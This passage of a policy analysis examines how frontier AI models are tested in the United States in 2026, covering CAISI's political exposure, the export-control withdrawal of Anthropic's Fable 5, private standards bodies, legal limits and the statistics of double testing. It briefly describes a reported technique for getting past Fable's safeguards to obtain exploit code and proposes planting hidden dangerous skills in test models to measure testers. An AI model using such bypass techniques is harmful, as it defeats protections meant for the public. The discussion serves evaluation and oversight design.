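By November, CAISI officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. CNA reported a senior Commerce official's claim that months earlier, in about April, Lutnick had invited the White House's Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the closer ties to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

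Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that CAISI's findings could be changed or toned down to please the technology industry, though the story gives no example of a changed finding. Political pressure could also make a tester too harsh. A director who knows that a predecessor lost the post over a past job at Anthropic has a reason not to look friendly to the company. Honestly reporting that an Anthropic model is safe might then be as risky for the director as reporting that a model from a company the White House favours is dangerous.

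Officials can distort government testing without changing a score. They can decide which models to test first, whether to pay for another month of work, and whether to release the result. In June, for example, officials halted CAISI's publications. Because each decision can have a legitimate reason, political pressure is as hard to prove as the influence of a client's money on a private tester.

### The Super Intelligence Force

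Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The SEC supervises FINRA, the model Hassabis wants to copy, so Clayton knows that model better than most intelligence officials would.

The other members of the Super Intelligence Force include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026), as well as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

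Some people think, plausibly, that bringing CAISI closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Distance from the White House has hardly protected CAISI, which has a tiny budget and was not mentioned in the AI section of a national security memo in June. The personnel office helps set federal hiring and pay rules, so its director could help CAISI recruit. Britain's institute grew out of a 2023 taskforce that started with £100 million and whose chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its history suggests that closeness to political leaders can bring a testing body resources without preventing it from publishing results.

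The force's purpose makes the American case more worrying. Trump wants the force to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton has said, "The risk of not being first is high." Someone with that priority may not welcome a test that delays an American model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, which is partly why Congress split it in 1974.

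Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objected, telling the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief frames model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His objection is weaker for CBRN and cyber tests, which are national security matters, but more secrecy around those tests would make political interference harder to detect.

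### Remedies for each threat

Several of the Gujarat changes would help when developers pay their own testers, but would do little about political control. The table compares them with two other safeguards, fixed terms and published methods.

| Remedy | Effect on payment by the tested | Effect on political control | AI testing by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stops a developer from choosing a lenient tester | Little, because the same officials direct the government's testers | OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own embedded evaluators |
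| Pooled fees | A tester's income doesn't depend on pleasing one client | Could give an agency steadier income, but officials could still overrule its staff | SAFA has published no fee rules |
| Fixed terms | A long contract protects a tester that reports bad news | Protects a director if the law limits early dismissal | Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI. CAISI lost two directors in 2026 |
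| Published methods | Outsiders can spot a weak threshold | Outsiders can notice when officials change a test | UK AISI publishes test designs and scores. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments |
| Repeat tests | Expose a lenient tester | Expose a distorted result if the second tester answers to someone else | The American and British institutes tested two models together in 2024 |

Random assignment needs several testers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two organisations can run a serious biology test, a developer still has a 50% chance of getting the one it prefers, and both organisations will expect to be assigned to that developer again. A standards body could start with cyber tests, where it would find more qualified firms, and pay new biology testers to train until it had enough.

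A tester can also refuse payment. METR has said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Developers still control that access. Anthropic's agreement not to veto METR's findings protects the report only after the work is done.

A fixed term for CAISI's director would need an act of Congress, and courts might not uphold it, since American courts have given presidents more freedom to dismiss officials in recent years. Publishing the methods in advance would take less effort and be harder to undo, because people would already know the thresholds. For secret tests, CAISI or the NSA could give the method to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members could later check whether anyone had changed it.

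Having a second tester repeat the tests is the most promising remedy for both threats, because company funding and presidential pressure rarely bias two testers in the same direction. The 2024 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 came close to this, but the two institutes worked together and could have made the same mistakes. In a stronger check, a government tester would repeat a random fifth of a private tester's tasks on the same version of the model, without telling the private tester which ones.

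## Who can act on a failed test

Even an accurate test prevents harm only if someone acts on a bad result. CAISI can't block a release. If its staff find that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, they can tell the developer, warn other agencies and ask for a delay. Executive Order 14409 gives them no stronger power, because it bars treating its test as a licensing scheme. Yet ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

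### The Fable and Mythos restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had heavy safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The company received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

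The two sides disagree about what led to this, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. According to David Sacks, a trusted partner had shown officials a way round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. The partner was Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

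Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. All of them could write the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary of CAISI's view is accurate, the government withdrew a model whose safeguards its own testing centre rated highly.

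The government lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

In return, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Howard Lutnick quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models and their safeguards, staff to help its testers, and computing power.

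OpenAI also disliked the White House's request that it limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Sam Altman said he didn't object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had agreed how bad a safeguard failure must be before someone acts. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. Their draft rates a technique by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability, if Anthropic's tests are right, but high on ease of discovery, because it was little more than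 a request to fix a program's flaws. Such a scale would help testers explain their findings, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, and the companies writing the scale have an interest in setting that score high.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

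Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries, except lawful residents. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

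Either way, the department had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights would probably qualify. But Fable's customers never received the weights. They sent requests to an online service, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

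The department's best reply is that rivals can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities in this way, access gives them part of the technology. But the rules already treat a similar case differently. Under the rule on releases inside the country, showing a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs is not an export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Rozenshtein thought it at least plausible that the department had the authority, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, though he wrote the day before the letter became public.

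A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

Even if the courts accepted this use of export law, it would be a poor way to stop a dangerous model. It sorts people by nationality, so it would leave an American criminal with access while locking out a foreign engineer at Anthropic who could repair the fault. It also exempts software that is already widely available, so it is weakest against published weights. Its one clear advantage is speed, since Anthropic cut off access within hours of the letter.

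### What a private body could do

A private body has no equivalent of the Commerce Department's letter. If SAFA tested a model and found that it could help a novice make a pathogen, SAFA could refuse a certificate, publish the result or expel the developer, but none of these would stop the developer from selling the model. Expulsion might make matters worse, because SAFA would lose access to the developer's later models as well as the developer's fees.

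A certificate has force when other people insist on it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested the safety of electrical goods in the United States since the 1890s, can't ban dangerous ones. But retailers and insurers look for its mark, and federal rules require that certain workplace equipment be certified by a recognised laboratory. The government decides which laboratories to recognise, and UL is one of several.

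An AI certificate could gain force in the same way. Insurers could refuse to cover a bank that runs an uncertified model, or federal agencies could refuse to buy uncertified models. Government purchasing would probably be the quickest route, since the president can change many purchasing rules without Congress. It would matter much less to a developer with few government customers, and not at all to someone who downloads a free model to attack a water company. Congress would have to pass a law to make certification a condition of sale, as Hassabis eventually wants.

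### How SEC supervision makes FINRA's rules binding

FINRA shows how such a law can work. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and later amendments, a firm that trades securities for the public must, with narrow exceptions, belong to a registered association, and FINRA is in practice the only one. A firm that loses its membership therefore generally has to stop trading for the public.

FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it if it fits the statute. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. When FINRA punishes a broker, the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. If FINRA fails to enforce the law, the SEC can restrict its activities or remove its officers.

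The White House draft that stalled in August would have created a self-regulatory organisation by executive order. The order could perhaps also have required the SEC to receive the organisation's reports. It could not have made membership compulsory for AI developers, because FINRA's power over brokers comes from a statute and no similar statute covers AI models.

The SEC's procedure would also need changes to suit AI tests. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a rule after publishing it, and a difficult rule can take up to 240 days. Hassabis wants to revise the tests about once a quarter, so a new set could be out of date before the supervisor approved it. The supervisor also couldn't publish secret test questions for comment. It could approve a general threshold and let the private body change the questions. But then the private body would in practice decide how hard the test is, and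 courts have been scrutinizing such arrangements more closely.

### What the courts allow

American courts let a private body help the government regulate if a public agency keeps the final say. The leading recent case on FINRA is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah broker, of disobeying an order to stop mistreating its customers and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business while waiting.

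In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. But FINRA could continue its case, and the court did not decide whether FINRA's wider structure is lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, although a private company calculates the figures used to set the fees that carriers pay into it. The majority accepted this arrangement because the Federal Communications Commission appoints the company's board, supervises its work and sets the fee rate itself.

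Horse racing is a closer parallel to AI, because Congress created the sport's private safety authority in 2020 with a structure similar to FINRA's. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could only check the authority's rules against the statute and couldn't change them. Congress then gave the FTC power to rewrite the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected that the authority could still investigate and sue people without enough FTC control. Other appeals courts upheld the law. After the telephone case, the Supreme Court sent the dispute back for reconsideration.

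Suppose Congress gave SAFA power to keep failed models off the market. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a developer should be able to get government review before a ban that could ruin it takes effect. The reviewing agency would need people who could judge whether the test was sound, and some of them would need security clearances for a nuclear or advanced cyber test. An agency that had closed its own testing programme would struggle to provide that review. It might have to accept SAFA's result without being able to check it, and courts distrust that kind of review.

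The government could still act quickly in an emergency. The private body could report its finding, and the agency could impose a short ban on its own authority while it reviewed the evidence.

### Antitrust and agreements between rivals

Competitors who agree on when to release their products risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Sharing a description of a new attack usually carries little legal risk. Agreeing on a common test is riskier, particularly if a small rival can't afford it. Agreeing not to release a stronger model for six months is the riskiest, since it directly limits what customers can buy.

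Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In 1988 it refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel conduit (the pipe that holds electrical wiring) who had packed a private standards body's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. An AI standards body that let its founders vote to exclude open-weight rivals could face a similar claim.

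In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Days later Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He objected that the companies wanted "barriers to entry" that would protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, describes his remarks as the first public sign of how the administration saw such an exemption, though Ferguson stressed that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

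A month earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their near-weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Someone who sees those releases as proof of a healthy market will naturally dislike a plan to slow them.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that his company saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also cites experts who pointed to an earlier statement from antitrust authorities allowing companies to share cybersecurity information. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because Lehane was defending talks, while Amodei also wanted rivals to coordinate on slowing development.

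Officials could promise not to prosecute, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The Defense Production Act may already offer more security. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but no one has tested whether it could cover a pause in AI releases. An act of Congress would be safer still and could limit the antitrust exemption to tests that a public agency had approved.

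### A federal agency that could block a release

Amodei published his plan for a federal agency on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. The agency could block or reverse a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the testing done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance.

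The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those thresholds would exempt most startups, which weakens the accusation about dominance. Tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three dangers. They would not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the NNSA's work would still need a separate arrangement.

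The agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required assessments.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access to do the job properly.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as released, even with its safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers several optional protections against abuse. One would require the agency to go to court for each remedy, but allow temporary measures when a catastrophe was imminent. Another would restrict the agency to the four grounds and prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

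Under that last restriction, the government probably couldn't have withdrawn Fable in June. It had a report from Amazon about one technique, but no independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. People who thought the June decision was arbitrary will see this as a merit of the plan. But the restriction is a serious weakness when threats are secret. If a private evaluator cleared a model and the NSA then found that it could defeat a military network's defences, the government could not act on the NSA's finding. Anthropic's framework could avoid this problem because it allows a government agency to serve as the evaluator, but Congress would have to fund that agency properly.

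OpenAI's proposal provides weaker control over a model's release. It would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. If CAISI were underfunded, the compulsory test would become a waiting period. OpenAI's plan also relies on private assessors that mostly don't exist yet. The institute thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since it would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

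None of this was federal law in December 2026. The American AI Security Act, which would require NSA review, was only a few weeks old. The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, has a clause on independent verification. Such a clause gives outsiders a right to check a developer's claims, but a bad report changes little unless the statute also imposes a penalty or a delay. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic leadership.

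### State laws, the accord and Australia

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. As passed, it required no independent audit and gave nobody the power to approve a model before release. Amodei lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, among the transparency laws Anthropic supported. The recommendations Newsom published in November would require independent testing in California, but they are not binding without legislation.

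A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A fixed schedule makes an audit harder to avoid, but it doesn't ensure that models are tested before release. A developer could launch a model the day after one assessment and sell it for almost four months before the next. Also testing each important release before launch would prevent this, at a higher cost.

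State laws can also do some of what a private standards body leaves undone. If SAFA wrote a good protocol, California could require developers to follow it and punish those that didn't. The protocol would then bind Meta, which SAFA's first assessments were not expected to cover, as long as Meta did business in the state. A federal law could override such a requirement. Anthropic says in its framework that Congress should do this only if it adopts rules at least as strong as the framework's.

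The White House accord of September has even less legal force than the state laws. A signatory that ignored its external auditor would break only a promise. Consumer law could give that promise some force. The FTC can sue a company that misleads its customers, and Ferguson said in August that its AI cases focus on firms whose products don't perform as advertised. A developer that advertised a clean audit it had never received could therefore face an FTC suit.

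A day after the accord was signed, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported an FTC investigation of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. But a deception case depends on a false claim. A developer that openly admitted failing a biology test and released the model anyway would have deceived nobody, so the FTC would need another ground to stop it.

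Australia's plan of November 2026 combines a regulator, a public institute and independent evaluation. A private evaluator could do much of the technical work and the public institute could check it, while the regulator would decide what the developer must do. It was still only a plan in December, and its strength will depend on whether the regulator gets the power to delay a release. Australia would also face a problem that the US government doesn't, because the leading developers are American. If Australia demanded changes to a model, the company could launch it everywhere else first, and anyone could copy weights published abroad.

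## Four ways to divide the testing

Australia wants a regulator, a public institute and independent evaluators to share the oversight of frontier models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The United States already has the NSA, the NNSA and CAISI, and may soon have SAFA as well. It could arrange private and government testers in four main ways:

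- Replacement: the private body does all the testing, and the agencies either stop or accept its results.
- Division by domain: each type of danger has one tester. The agencies might take nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, for example, and the private body biology and chemistry.
- Double testing: the private body and an agency test the same model for the same danger, and neither sees the other's result until both have finished.
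- Supervision: the private body runs the tests, but a government agency approves its rules, can check its work and has the final say.

Real plans can mix these four approaches. Hassabis's design would at first be closest to a division by domain, because the private body would work with the agencies on national security.

### One model under each arrangement

Imagine that a developer submits a new model 30 days before its planned launch. The company's own tests have left three doubts:

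- The model gave a long, confident answer to a question about a difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Nobody at the company can tell whether the answer is right.
- The model outscores specialists on written virology questions. But in a small laboratory trial, three of ten beginners who used it finished the work, compared with two of ten who didn't.
- With a simple agent, the model took over a practice network in two of ten attempts.

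Suppose the nuclear answer is correct, the model gives no real help with growing a virus, and a better agent would take over the network in seven of ten attempts. None of the testers knows any of this. A good arrangement would lead the developer to block the nuclear answers, leave the biology answers unrestricted, and limit access to the hacking skills until defenders had prepared.

Under replacement, the private body does well on cyber. Its engineers spend two weeks improving the agent, reach seven successes in ten, and persuade the developer to launch with restrictions. They also know from laboratory trials on older models that a high written score is weak evidence of danger, so they raise no objection on biology. But they can't judge the nuclear answer. Their physicist finds it plausible, but no weapons scientist can confirm it to someone without a clearance. The body could insist that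 the model refuse every question about weapon design, which would block this answer along with many harmless ones. If the developer planned to publish the weights, though, users could remove the refusals, and the decision would depend entirely on whether the answer was right.

Under a division by domain, the NNSA takes the nuclear question, the NSA takes cyber and the private body takes biology. A weapons scientist recognises the correct answer within days, and the NNSA gives the developer a list of subjects to block without saying which one caused the concern. The private body clears the model on biology. The cyber result depends on the NSA alone, since no one else tests for it. Its team finds the danger if it builds a strong agent, but if the team is busy and uses a simple one, it gets the same two successes in ten as the company.

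Some dangers also cross the boundary between domains. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences. A model that could break into this software would pose a biological danger through a cyber skill. The NSA might leave testing for this to the private body's biologists, who might never test a model's hacking.

Under double testing, the NSA reports two successes in ten on cyber and the private body reports seven. They compare their methods as far as secrecy allows, and the NSA learns that its agent was weak. On biology the disagreement is reversed, because the government's experts worry about the written score and the private body doesn't. Somebody then has to decide whose view prevails, and the launch may be delayed while the testers argue. The two testers also have to start on the same day, because if each took 30 days and the second waited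 for the first, the developer would wait two months.

Under supervision, the private body tests the model and sends a report to the government on day 20. What happens to the nuclear answer then depends on the supervisor. The SEC, which Bessent's plan would have put in charge, has no weapons scientists and would probably accept a report that found nothing wrong. A supervisor that could call on the NNSA would send the nuclear questions there, and could also ask the NSA to repeat part of the cyber test. In practice, supervision is close to replacement if the supervisor only reads reports, and close to double testing if it has its own testers.

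### When a second tester helps

A simple probability calculation clarifies the value of double testing. The error rates in it are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates for AI testers.

Suppose two testers each miss a danger with probability p, and their errors have correlation r. The chance that both miss it is p² + r·p(1−p). The first term is the chance that both miss it if their errors are independent, and the second is the added chance from their tendency to make the same mistakes. The second term is zero when r is 0 and largest when r is 1, which means the testers always fail on the same models.

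If each tester misses 20% of dangers (p = 20%), the share that both miss is 4% when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1. In the last case, the second tester catches nothing the first one missed. A government might therefore gain more from a second tester that works differently from the first than from one that is slightly better.

Two testers can make the same errors because they use the same public benchmark or agent software, or because the developer gives both of them a version of the model with some safeguards still on. They can also make the same errors because they grade in the same way. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. He said a tester has to look at all the agent's steps to notice a serious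 mistake along the way. Two testers who check only the final result will both miss that mistake.

A standards body can make testers' errors more correlated by giving them common protocols. The shared tools that Nguyen and colleagues want the industry to fund would make results comparable, but a flaw in them would affect every tester. The body could avoid much of this problem by standardising how testers count and report results while letting them write their own tasks.

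A second tester can also stop safe models by mistake. Suppose each tester raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models and either one can stop a release. If their errors are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of safe models. The table compares this rule with others.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 5% |
| Two testers, either can stop a release, r = 0 | 4% | 9.75% |
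| Two testers, either can stop a release, r = 0.5 | 12% | about 7.4% |
| Two testers, both must agree to stop a release, r = 0 | 36% | 0.25% |

The last rule, which delays a release only if both testers agree, misses more dangerous models than a single tester would, because either tester's mistake is enough to let one through. A developer that offered to accept a second tester on this condition would weaken the system.

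How much the extra false alarms matter depends on how common dangerous models are. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, adding an independent second tester catches 1.6 more of them and stops about 4.3 more safe ones. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, it stops about 29 safe models for every additional dangerous one it catches. That might still be worthwhile for a model that could help start a pandemic, which would do far more harm than a few weeks' delay. It would not be worthwhile for a modest hacking skill that rival models already have. A disagreement between the testers could also trigger a longer test instead of an automatic stop, which would do less harm when the alarm was false.

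The nuclear case is different because the two testers are so unequal. If the agency misses 20% of nuclear dangers and a private tester without clearances misses 90%, replacing the agency with the private tester would raise the miss rate from 20% to 90%. Using both would lower it only to 18% (0.2 × 0.9), assuming their errors are unrelated. If the private tester caught only obvious cases that the agency would catch anyway, the rate would stay at 20%. The private tester could still raise as many false alarms as any other.

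A second nuclear tester therefore needs clearances. The US nuclear weapons programme offers a precedent, as the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories review each other's design work. If a second cleared team also missed 20% of dangers, and its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first team's, the two teams together would miss only 12%. In a plan for the Federation of American Scientists, Iris Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess cyber tests. This could bring a similar benefit, although the centres' existing contracts with the agencies could make their errors more like the agencies' own.

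### Models that two testers have examined

Government institutes have already tested some of the same models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 plan for federal legislation, notes that developers work with both CAISI and UK AISI. The two institutes' 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 covered biology, cyber and software development. Each institute ran some tasks of its own, and they published their findings together.

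In 2025 both institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI looked for ways an attacker could take control of the agent, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses CAISI found. UK AISI focused on the agent's safeguards against biological misuse. This was closer to dividing the work by domain than to testing the same thing twice.

Neither case gives a value for r. To estimate it, researchers would need many models that both institutes had tested separately, and a way to find out afterwards which ones were dangerous. They could partly meet this need by secretly training a dangerous skill into a test model and recording which testers found it. A standards body could organise such an exercise with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skills.

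A second tester can also help when outsiders suspect a developer of exaggerating. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, say that some people dismissed the restriction as a publicity move but that UK AISI's tests supported the company. The American government also had access to the model, and if it had published its results, outsiders could have compared them with the British ones.

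Two findings can also seem to conflict when both are right. In the dispute over Fable 5, Amazon found an easy way past safeguards that CAISI reportedly praised. Both findings could be right, because a filter can stop nearly every attack and still have one easy gap. Double testing needs a rule for weighing such findings, set before the results arrive. Otherwise, the most alarming result will probably decide the matter.

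Car safety has a longer record of public and private testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private group funded by insurers, runs its own crash tests on many of the same models. In 2012 it added a test that the government's tests didn't cover, in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested got one of its two best ratings, and carmakers then redesigned many models to do better.

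Insurers save money when fewer people get hurt, so they have good reason to look for faults. SAFA's founders, by contrast, would be testing products they sell. A private AI tester paid by insurers, banks or power companies would resemble the car institute more closely than SAFA would, and it would probably share fewer of the developers' errors.

### What each party wants

SAFA's planners hadn't settled whether it would run tests itself, and they disagree about CAISI. Some doubt that the centre has the resources for the job, while others, according to 李, want to keep its tests and add more.

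The reports don't mention anyone in the group who wants CAISI to close. SAFA could add to CAISI's work by testing skills that CAISI has no time for, which would be a division by domain, or by repeating CAISI's most important tests as a check. Dividing by domain would cost less and would probably appeal more to the founders, since they would face fewer conflicting results, but repeating tests would be more likely to catch errors. The reports rely on unnamed people describing unfinished plans, which may have changed since September.

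OpenAI is helping to plan SAFA and is also one of CAISI's strongest supporters. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's June plan gives a good reason: the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that "no private company can replicate". OpenAI would make CAISI a permanent institution and let it offer better pay and hire faster. CAISI would carry out the compulsory evaluations and certify private assessors, who would review developers regularly. Developers could still share a model with other testers before or during CAISI's review.

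OpenAI's proposal combines double testing with supervision, but without the power to stop a release. A developer that disagreed with CAISI would have to publish the finding and explain its response, but could then release the model anyway. OpenAI has a respectable reason for leaving that power out, since it doesn't want one official to decide which models the public may use, but the omission also serves its commercial interest as a company that sells models.

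In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) questions the need for private assessors. The government uses such assessors for cloud services because there are far too many for officials to check themselves, but there are only a few frontier developers. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private testing might make sense later, if companies release more versions and use more models internally. Khan suggests giving CAISI a short extension when it runs out of time, instead of automatically permitting the launch as OpenAI proposes.

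Khan also describes a draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what it gets now. Most of the new money would have to go to staff and secure computers.

In May 2026, a month before Trump's order, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, published a plan for a narrower government role. Developers would voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If public, objective tests showed that the model threatened important computer systems, CAISI would immediately warn CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA could then pay for help, such as searching vulnerable networks for flaws, from a fund Congress had already created.

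In this plan, the test gives defenders early warning. CAISI wouldn't need to judge whether the model should go on sale, and Congress wouldn't need to pass a law. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could force developers to take part under existing law, but they think companies have their own reasons to agree. They imagine a developer releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before an election. If something then went wrong with the voting systems, people would blame the company, even if its model wasn't involved. A short government test beforehand would give the company some protection.

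The plan depends on several uncertain steps. CISA's director can open the fund only if a "specific significant incident" is likely to happen imminently, and a model release that makes attacks easier in general may not qualify. Ball and Frazier think a widely available hacking model would probably count as a significant incident, but they say less about whether it would be specific. Two or three weeks is also a short time for a small town or a hospital to repair its network. The plan covers only cyberattacks, and a similar warning would be much less useful for biology, because the public can't install a patch against a new virus.

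Ball later concluded that the June order had gone well beyond a voluntary test. He called it a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", according to SmarterX, whose podcast discussed his essay. If he is right, a narrow voluntary role may be hard to keep narrow, because developers who fear export controls will treat an official's request as an order even when it is formally voluntary. Someone who shares this worry could prefer a private body for that reason alone.

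Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want any public or private body to govern AI safety, according to ETV Bharat, so his position doesn't fit any of the four arrangements.

### The case for replacement and the reply

The shortage of testers is a good argument for replacement. Nguyen and colleagues say that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies. If only a few dozen people can do the hardest work, dividing them between two organisations might leave both too weak.

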